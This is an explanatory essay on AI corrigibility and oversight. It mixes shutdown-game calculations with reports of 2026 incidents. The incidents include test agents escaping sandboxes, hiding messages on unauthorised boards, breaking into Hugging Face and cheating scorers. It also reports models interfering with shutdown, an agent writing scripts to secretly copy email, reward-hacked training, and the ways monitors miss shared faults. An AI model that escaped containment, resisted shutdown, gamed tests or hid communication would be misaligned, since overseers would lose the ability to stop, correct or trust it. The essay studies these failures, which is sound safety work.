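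| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing unlikely | Make pressing likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 91.5 | 63.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 140 | 120 | 99.5 | 135.5 |

If the system gets a reward of 60 when people press the button, it tries to stop them, and if it gets 140, it tries to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. It has no reason to interfere only when the reward is 100, which matches what it would earn if nobody pressed the button. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that this balance is fragile. The system would tamper with the button if it could put the parts to some slightly profitable use, so that tampering raised its earnings to 101 instead of lowering them to 95.

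The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved more generally that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably try to stop people from pressing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that this makes dangerous resistance likely. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, and not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. By contrast, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. He adds that a system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of them. His objections show that resistance is not inevitable, but they also mean that a system's willingness to stop depends on its values, which developers may have got wrong.

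### When obedience costs value

Always obeying people can also make a system perform worse. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what a person wants and then acts on its own estimate. The second robot does better if the person sometimes gives wrong orders and the robot has an accurate model of the person. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right.

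The advantage depends on how accurately the robot models what people want. For example, a delivery robot might know that its owner cares about time and cost but have no concept of noise. If the owner keeps ordering it to take a slower, quieter street, the robot treats the orders as mistakes. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys too little, and can do worse than one that always obeys. A robot whose model includes irrelevant considerations is more obedient. They recommend that designers err towards obedience for now. They also suggest a way to detect when a model is missing something. Under one common method of estimating what a person wants, a robot should nearly always follow the person's first order, so a robot that doesn't is probably missing something and should obey.

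Carey describes a worse mistake. An action is worth either +2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot assigns the disastrous outcome a value of +54. Objecting doesn't help, because the faulty robot prefers the action whatever the person tells it about their wishes. The disastrous outcome occurs in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the working robots can make up.

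An off switch makes no difference if the faulty robot can choose whether to respond to it. If the robot cannot override the switch, the person can order the safe alternative and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. This gain disappears if the robot can find a way around the switch.

### After a system has learned what it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that their game is limited because a system can learn about people's wishes only by giving them the chance to press the switch. If the robot in the first example could instead learn from the person's old messages to tell good actions from bad ones 99% of the time, and then act alone, the result would be worth 5.86, compared with 4.6 for deferring to the person who errs 10% of the time.

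*Problem of Fully Updated Deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that once a system has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no more reason to defer to them. If it foresees this, it also has a reason to avoid being shut down now, so that it can act on what it learns later. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is.

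If a system had learned what people want, its refusal to defer might do them little harm. The danger is that its designers left it uncertain about the wrong things. Soares and colleagues imagine a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. A reply on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that fully updated deference is not a strong argument against making systems uncertain about their goals, but concedes that the approach may have other problems that nobody can solve. Uncertainty gives people lasting protection only if what they want is among the possibilities the system considers.

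### What recent proofs assume

More recent work has relaxed some of the original assumptions. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the person and the system each know something the other doesn't. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. It knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the user knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, with these values if the code runs:

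| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the user should approve only on the new system, for an average value of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even a helpful system can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, always asking would be worth 2. But Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make a system defer less, and so can giving the person more information. They assume that both sides share a goal, that asking is free and that the game is played once.

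Asking a person usually takes time, so *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human oversight. In the first example, if the robot is 94% sure that the action is good, deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time gains only 0.14, and a small delay could outweigh that gain. People can keep the power to interrupt a system at any time without having to approve every action.

Other proposals make obedience a rule instead of a by-product of uncertainty. A finite penalty for ignoring a shutdown command can't enforce such a rule, because a system that would lose 1,000 by disobeying will still disobey to gain 5,000. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, that no ordinary scale of value can make disobedience always unacceptable. The penalty would have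 to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Designers would instead have to rank obedience first and use the task only to choose between equally obedient options, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their first letter before their second.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, used a ranking of this kind to guarantee corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates. It also points out that the original off-switch result works only for a system that is already trying to serve people, and building such a system is an unsolved problem. But a proof about a system's goal applies to a real system only if training gives it that goal. These methods may also make models perform worse. Thorstad argues that solutions to the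 shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" of this kind.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls corrigibility paradoxical in a system far more capable than people, because the system would have to accept limits it could overcome. It might accept them because developers had given it the right values, but then they would already have solved the larger problem. The paper also suggests that such a system might choose to stay corrigible because keeping people's trust has advantages. That would be welcome but hard to rely on, since the advantages might not last.

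### Errors across generations

Correction matters more when systems build their own successors, because a mistake in one version's aims could then pass to all the later ones.

If each new version of an AI system has a 98% chance of keeping the intended aims, the chance that ten in a row keep them is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If people audit every version and repair 80% of the failures before the next version begins, the chance of an unrepaired failure falls from 2% to 0.4% per version. The chance of keeping the aims through all ten versions then rises to 0.996¹⁰, or about 96%.

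| Generations | Aims kept without audits | Aims kept with audits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 13% | 67% |

These audits allow five times as many generations at the same risk. In Clark's example of a method that works 99.9% of the time, they would raise the chance of getting through 500 generations from 61% to about 90%.

The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same in every generation and doesn't depend on earlier ones. That assumption fails if every version learns from the same ambiguous sentence in its written principles. In the extreme case, either all ten versions misread it or none does, and the chance of no failure is 98% rather than 82%. But auditors who misread the sentence the same way would miss the failure every time.

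The chance of keeping the aims may also fall with each generation. If it starts at 98% and falls by one percentage point each time, about 51% of runs without audits keep the aims for ten generations. Audits may deteriorate too, especially if each version helps to audit the next. Suppose the chance without audits stays at 98% per generation. If audits catch 80% of failures throughout, the chance of keeping the aims for all ten generations is 96%, but if they catch none after the fifth, it drops to 89%. Audits also take time, which is one reason to want the option of pausing development.

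On the other hand, systems might repair some errors themselves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports the view of Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, that a roughly corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible. Suppose a version with the wrong aims has a 50% chance of producing a successor with the right ones, while a version with the right aims still has a 2% chance of producing a successor with the wrong ones. The share of versions with the right aims would then settle at about 96%. *The Veto Variable* conjectures the opposite of Christiano's view, but notes that no result settles the question. The data-processing argument suggests that such a recovery would need some record of the original aims from outside the loop.

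### Changing the goal

A system may do exactly what people told it to do, and they may still come to regret it. Suppose people have to choose between two goals for a powerful system and have a 60% chance of picking the better one. The better goal is worth 100 over the system's lifetime and the other is worth nothing. If they can never change their choice, it is worth 60 on average. If they can choose again after a tenth of that time, when experience has made them 90% likely to be right, the total is

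0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 90 = 87

The extra 27 comes from being able to change their minds, and the system made no error in either case.

The off-switch game leaves this out because the person's wishes are fixed and the robot only has to discover them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows wishes to change from round to round, but only in an order settled before the game begins. The paper proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when wishes change in response to events in the game. Real wishes do change in this way, and a system can influence them. Neth warns that an assistant might have an incentive to change its user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. People could then keep the power to choose a new goal but lose the independent judgement they need to use it.

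### Losing leverage

People can influence an institution that depends on them even without formal authority over it. If a company needs 100 engineers to finish a model and they refuse to work on an unsafe version, the company has to listen. Once AI does 95% of the work, the same refusal may delay the model by only a few days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society's main systems through small steps like this, without a hostile AI or a sudden takeover.

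When people depend on a system, its off switch can become useless even if it still works. In the first example, switching off was worth zero. Suppose that hospitals and banks have since come to rely on the system, so that switching it off is now worth −30. A person will then allow even an action they know is worth −20, because stopping the system would be worse. They will also allow the good action, so having the system defer to them is worth −2, the same as letting it act without them. To keep the switch useful, people have to maintain another way of getting the work done, which is expensive and looks wasteful until they need it.

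*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. If early disruption slowed progress, people would have more time to respond. But a company that replaces its staff can lose the ability to work without AI well before anything disrupts society as a whole.

### When people correct the wrong things

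The calculations so far assume that auditors never damage a successor that already has the right aims. If they spoil 1% of these sound successors by trying to "repair" them, the chance of keeping the aims for ten generations falls from 96% to 87%. At about 1.6%, the audits have no net benefit, because there are 49 times as many sound successors as faulty ones.

Errors that people share are worse than random ones. If everyone with authority over a system believes that a harmless medical treatment is dangerous, they will correct the system every time it recommends the treatment, and successors trained on those corrections will inherit the mistake. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) therefore argues for eventually handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that can change their values in response to moral arguments, and thinks this would be much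 better than locking in today's values. The proposal applies only to systems that are already aligned, coherent and well tested. Until people can establish that a system meets those conditions, handing over the decisions would remove their way of finding out that the tests were wrong.

Whoever can correct an AI system may also use that power for their own benefit. Suppose an action would benefit the controller by 5 units and harm everyone else by 20. A system that defers to the controller will carry it out, and the more reliably corrigible the system is, the less it will resist. Nayebi (2026) calls corrigibility a more "universally neutral" target than specifying all human values. It is neutral about the goal, but it still gives power to particular people. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay about small groups with the power to shape humanity's future, says there is "an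 enormous moral hazard" in this.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists unanswered questions about a national or international off switch, including which authorities should control it and how to protect it from hackers or from an AI system that wants to shut down its rivals. Part of the answer may be to separate the power to stop a system from the power to give it a new goal. If other ways of doing the work exist, wrongly stopping a system loses only the benefits it would have produced, while giving it a new goal could do almost unlimited harm. It would make sense to let any one of several people stop a system but require many of them to agree before changing its goal.

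## What has happened when correction failed or came late

In the off-switch game, a person sees the robot's proposed action before it happens, but companies that tested AI agents in 2026 often learned what the agents had done weeks or months later, when it was too late to stop it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Agents taking the test got out of their isolated computers, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. An unreleased research model did most of this.

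OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it show that staff had several earlier chances to step in.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages on an unauthorised message board and reached the internet | One OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
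| July 4–5 | Overloaded an internal service they had taken over | OpenAI took the service offline, then resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI did not respond until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off network access |
| July 19–20 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI followed up an alert, began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the attack |

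Containment came almost eight weeks after the first sighting and 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI's monitoring worked in June, and the responders found the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

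Hugging Face had noticed within days, without knowing whose agents they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts its security alerts helped reveal the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the security team had cut network access by July 13. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it switched to an open model on its own computers.

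METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, around 1,200 agents were involved. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

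The effort was pointless even as a way to cheat, because most of the agents already had the right answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. The test had also encouraged persistence, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Some agents questioned whether they were allowed to attack another company. When one paused over this, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

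OpenAI also found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded it. The run had plenty of feedback, but nobody corrected the errors in that feedback in time.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the episode a "significant loss of control", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations panel uses that term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, but it did not finish shutting down the whole family of models until July 23. Six days later, it found another version it had missed.

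### Incidents that companies found later

Companies found more incidents once they began searching their records. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

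People reading a sample of records would probably have missed the Anthropic cases. If each break-in took place in a single run, someone who read 1,000 of the 141,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding one. Companies therefore need automated searches to find rare faults, but these detect only the kinds of faults that someone has thought to look for.

Many of these incidents did little harm. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure on September 25 that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case, they collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agency said they had accessed nothing private. Nobody had intervened, so correction does not explain the lack of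 harm.

Outsiders can also learn of a fault long after the company does. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that while OpenAI dealt with the Hugging Face attack, it delayed disclosing another case, in which agents had used a public wiki to communicate. During those weeks, other developers could not check their agents for the same behaviour. OpenAI is now working on rules for when to disclose such incidents.

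### Faults that pass from one model to another

When OpenAI cleaned up its internal service in early July, it erased the agents' messages. But the agents that set up the new board came from a model that had trained while the old board was in use, and the cleanup did not change that model's weights. OpenAI later locked the weights away and stopped work on models derived from that one, because they may inherit its faults.

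A trait that one model inherits from another can be very hard to see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait and had it write data that seemed unrelated to it. In one experiment, they told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out everything except plain lists of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, about 60% of its answers were owls, up from 12%.

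They repeated the test with a teacher that had learned to give harmful answers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems.

It disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. On any input, this shifts the output by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student takes a small training step to match the teacher's output, using squared error, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step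 and the teacher's own change is

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, whatever the data are about. If the two models start from different weights, nothing guarantees that the overlap is positive. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but it covers one small step and a real training run takes many.

Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the effect and found it fragile. It depended on a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Developers may therefore be able to block it easily if they suspect it.

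The finding matters most for developers who train one model on the outputs of others built from the same base. A careful auditor could read and approve every line of the training data, and the fault could still pass to the student model. To catch it, the auditor would have to test the student's behaviour, and would need some idea of which behaviour to test. Faults could accumulate this way over generations of models, even with regular audits.

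A correction can introduce a fault. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that the company suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads).

### Whether models resist shutdown

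People may notice a fault and find that the system carries on anyway. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the research organisation Palisade, had models work through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

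Later versions of the test included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The rate of interference reached up to 97% and varied greatly with the wording. Oddly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model treated finishing the problems as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped interfering. The same instruction worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model.

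This is good evidence against the idea that the models wanted to survive, but it is less reassuring about whether people can stop them. Soares and colleagues' argument for expecting resistance applies to any goal that shutdown would interrupt, including finishing some maths problems. People are also most likely to need an off switch when they have given unclear instructions or failed to foresee what a system would do.

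In an experiment with a newer model and no shutdown command, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents the impossible task of finding the official answers to maths problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand account on andreyex.ru, reports that on October 20, 2026, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the maths test. Epoch noticed and set up a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. The agents sent 487 messages in three hours and kept trying to get into the site. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm. Because the agents had been told to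 persist, the case shows little about what they would do if someone told them to stop, but it does show that one careless instruction can outweigh the limits that people assume an agent will respect.

A shutdown can also fail without the model resisting it. On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert reached a human reviewer, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a rule that, for the most serious alerts, staff should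 pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

OpenAI says that its reward already penalised what the agent did. The feedback was right, but somebody still had to intervene. The company decided not to resume training that model.

### People who lose the skill to correct

People who rely on AI may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

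Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations.

The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something besides the use of AI may have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below their earlier unaided rate. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the loss of skill would be smaller than it appears, or doctors may have become less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

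A randomised trial with programmers gives firmer evidence about a related problem, the failure to learn a skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, they averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written programs needs most. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

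Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do well in the quiz, and those who had it write everything did badly. But they chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who asked more questions. The trial was small and tested people straight after a single short session. It can't show whether the gap would last, or what happens to experts who already have the skill.

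Even a moderate loss of skill would matter if people had to audit many generations of AI systems. The endoscopists' unaided rate fell by about a fifth. If auditors who used to catch 80% of faults also caught a fifth fewer, or 64%, the chance of keeping a system's aims intact through 100 generations would drop from 67% to 49%, assuming the same 2% failure rate as before. Auditors could keep in practice by doing some of the work without AI, much as the control group did, though a company in a hurry will see that as wasted time.

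### What the pauses cost

Companies did stop their own work several times in 2026, and none of these pauses lasted very long.

| Company | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, after the July attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, from about September 25 | About six days |
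| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments, over the summer | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Training of its latest model, announced after its stock market debut on November 19 | At least six weeks |

Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On September 28, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. The year before, it had released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some testers had doubts about it.

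OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but the company's total cost is unknown. Product work and some research continued throughout the first pause.

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about 20 days, or 5.5% of a year. Its permanent safeguards may slow work more. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If OpenAI monitored all its work this way and its computing budget stayed the same, it could do 1/1.2, or 83%, as much work, the equivalent of losing about 61 days a year. The actual loss must be smaller because the monitoring covers only part of the work, and OpenAI says the amount of computing power needed varies widely. Still, the estimate suggests that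 people who worry about pace should pay as much attention to ongoing monitoring as to the pauses.

The results show no clear slowdown from the pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after announcing its first pause, and METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled over a period that included the summer pause. The pauses may still have slowed the companies, but nobody knows how fast they would have moved without them.

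Both companies paused without waiting for their rivals, which is evidence against the simplest prediction, that competition makes pausing impossible. But the pauses were short and mostly followed public embarrassment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the six-week delay in an essay that called on the industry to slow down but described stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

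The effect of the pauses is also uncertain. The controls that OpenAI announced in August did not prevent the September incident. During the second pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported several other weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

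Some faults will appear only in use. After adding new controls, OpenAI restored limited internal access to a model built for long tasks and found behaviour its tests had missed. IT Brief UK reports that the model once tried to end every process it had permission to end, and the command failed only because it timed out. The company says it has since seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards, and that it has loosened the controls slightly because the first version interrupted the model too often.

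The June alert shows how much harm ignoring a warning can do, even if frequent interruptions are annoying. Stopping the test on June 27 would have delayed a single evaluation. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. Suppose that stopping for a warning takes a day, and that ignoring a real one leads to 20 days of paused training later. Stopping every time is then worthwhile if more than one warning in 20 is real. If far fewer are real, a company would do better to improve its alarms than to ignore them.

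## Whether people can correct work they cannot check themselves

Stopping for a warning helps only if somebody notices the problem, and people can read very little of what AI agents produce. One response is for people to step in at fewer points, use AI to help them check the work, and keep the most important decisions, rather than approve everything or be removed entirely. This works only if AI can help people find faults they would otherwise miss, and if people still use their own judgement when they have that help.

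### Where people can step in

Making a decision about a training run takes far less time than reading every output, and the decision affects everything the model will write. But the person making it knows less about any particular output than someone who reads it.

| Where people act | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every output | Time that grows with the amount of work, plus waiting | Faults the reader can't recognise |
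| A sample of outputs | A fixed number of hours | Most rare faults |
| Each training run | Preparation and review before the run | Faults that develop during the run |
| Each release | A delay to the product | Harm the model does inside the company before release |
| The written principles | Little, once people agree on them | Cases where the model misreads a principle |

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, from Apollo Research (2026), argues that release is too late to be the main checkpoint. The behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. A misaligned model that only staff are using might also tamper with its successor. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from earlier access, but the events of July support its argument.

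### Choosing what to read

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 20 of them are bad, and people have time to read 200. A random sample of 200 contains

200 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.4

bad outputs on average, and about two times in three it contains none. Now suppose a model flags the 200 outputs that look most suspicious, and these include 70% of the bad ones. People who read them find 14, provided they recognise a bad output when they see it. That is 35 times as many for the same effort. They also have to read 186 good outputs, which makes it hard to stay alert, and six bad ones go unread.

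OpenAI monitors its models in several layers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. Likely breaches of critical security limits then go to staff.

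Much of the gain disappears if the flagging model shares the faults of the model it reviews. Suppose 8 of the 20 bad outputs repeat a false claim about a drug, and both models treat the claim as true. The flagging model won't flag those 8. If it still catches 70% of the other 12, people find about 8 bad outputs instead of 14. If all 20 repeat the false claim, people may find none, which is worse than if they read outputs at random. Fixing the flagged outputs would make the system look better while leaving the shared mistake in place.

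Reading some outputs at random guards against this. If people read 50 random outputs from each batch, they will rarely see one of the eight in any single batch, but over 100 batches they will see about four such outputs. This is a slow way to find faults, but it doesn't depend on what the flagging model can recognise. Using a flagging model from another company might also help, since the hidden traits that Cloud and colleagues studied did not pass between models with different starting points. Still, companies train on much of the same text, so their models will share some mistakes.

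### Critiques, debate and weak teachers

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. The simplest is to have a model write a critique, so that someone reviewing a long program can check whether each reported bug is real instead of searching for bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) tested an OpenAI model called CriticGPT on code with naturally occurring errors. People preferred its critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported some bugs that did not exist, but people working with it made this mistake less often than the model alone.

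In a debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. These results are much better than those Wen and colleagues found when judges heard only one side. But the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Few research questions come with a text that settles them, and neither debater will point out a mistake that both of them make.

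Weak-to-strong training addresses a different problem, which is how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. A weak model stands in for people and teaches a stronger one by example. Researchers measure the result as

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student's best possible score − teacher)

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than its teacher but well below its own best. If a teacher scores 60%, and its student scores 75% but would score 80% with perfect teaching, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher's score and its own best.

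In April 2026, nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve the method. Two researchers had spent seven days on four existing techniques and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small open models. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their best technique scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, tasks the agents had not worked on. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the technique produced no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. On maths problems, one ignored the weak teacher and had the student pick the most common answer, which was usually right.

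In these experiments, the researchers already knew the right answers, so they could measure how well the student had done. People who oversee a system that knows more than they do would lack those answers, so they could not calculate how much of the gap it has recovered.

There is also some evidence that oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. When the stronger model was 400 Elo points ahead, which in chess would mean winning about ten games for every one lost, the overseer succeeded in about 52% of debates. In the other three games, one of which involved finding a flaw hidden in code, it succeeded 9% to 14% of the time. Games are only a rough guide to research, but a method that works at today's gap may fail at a larger one.

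### Agents that repair other models

Oversight might keep up with more capable systems if AI could also do the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to repair in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap between its original score and a perfect score the training had closed on each.

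The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing only what one benchmark measures. For example, a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and does nothing on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 40%.

The agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

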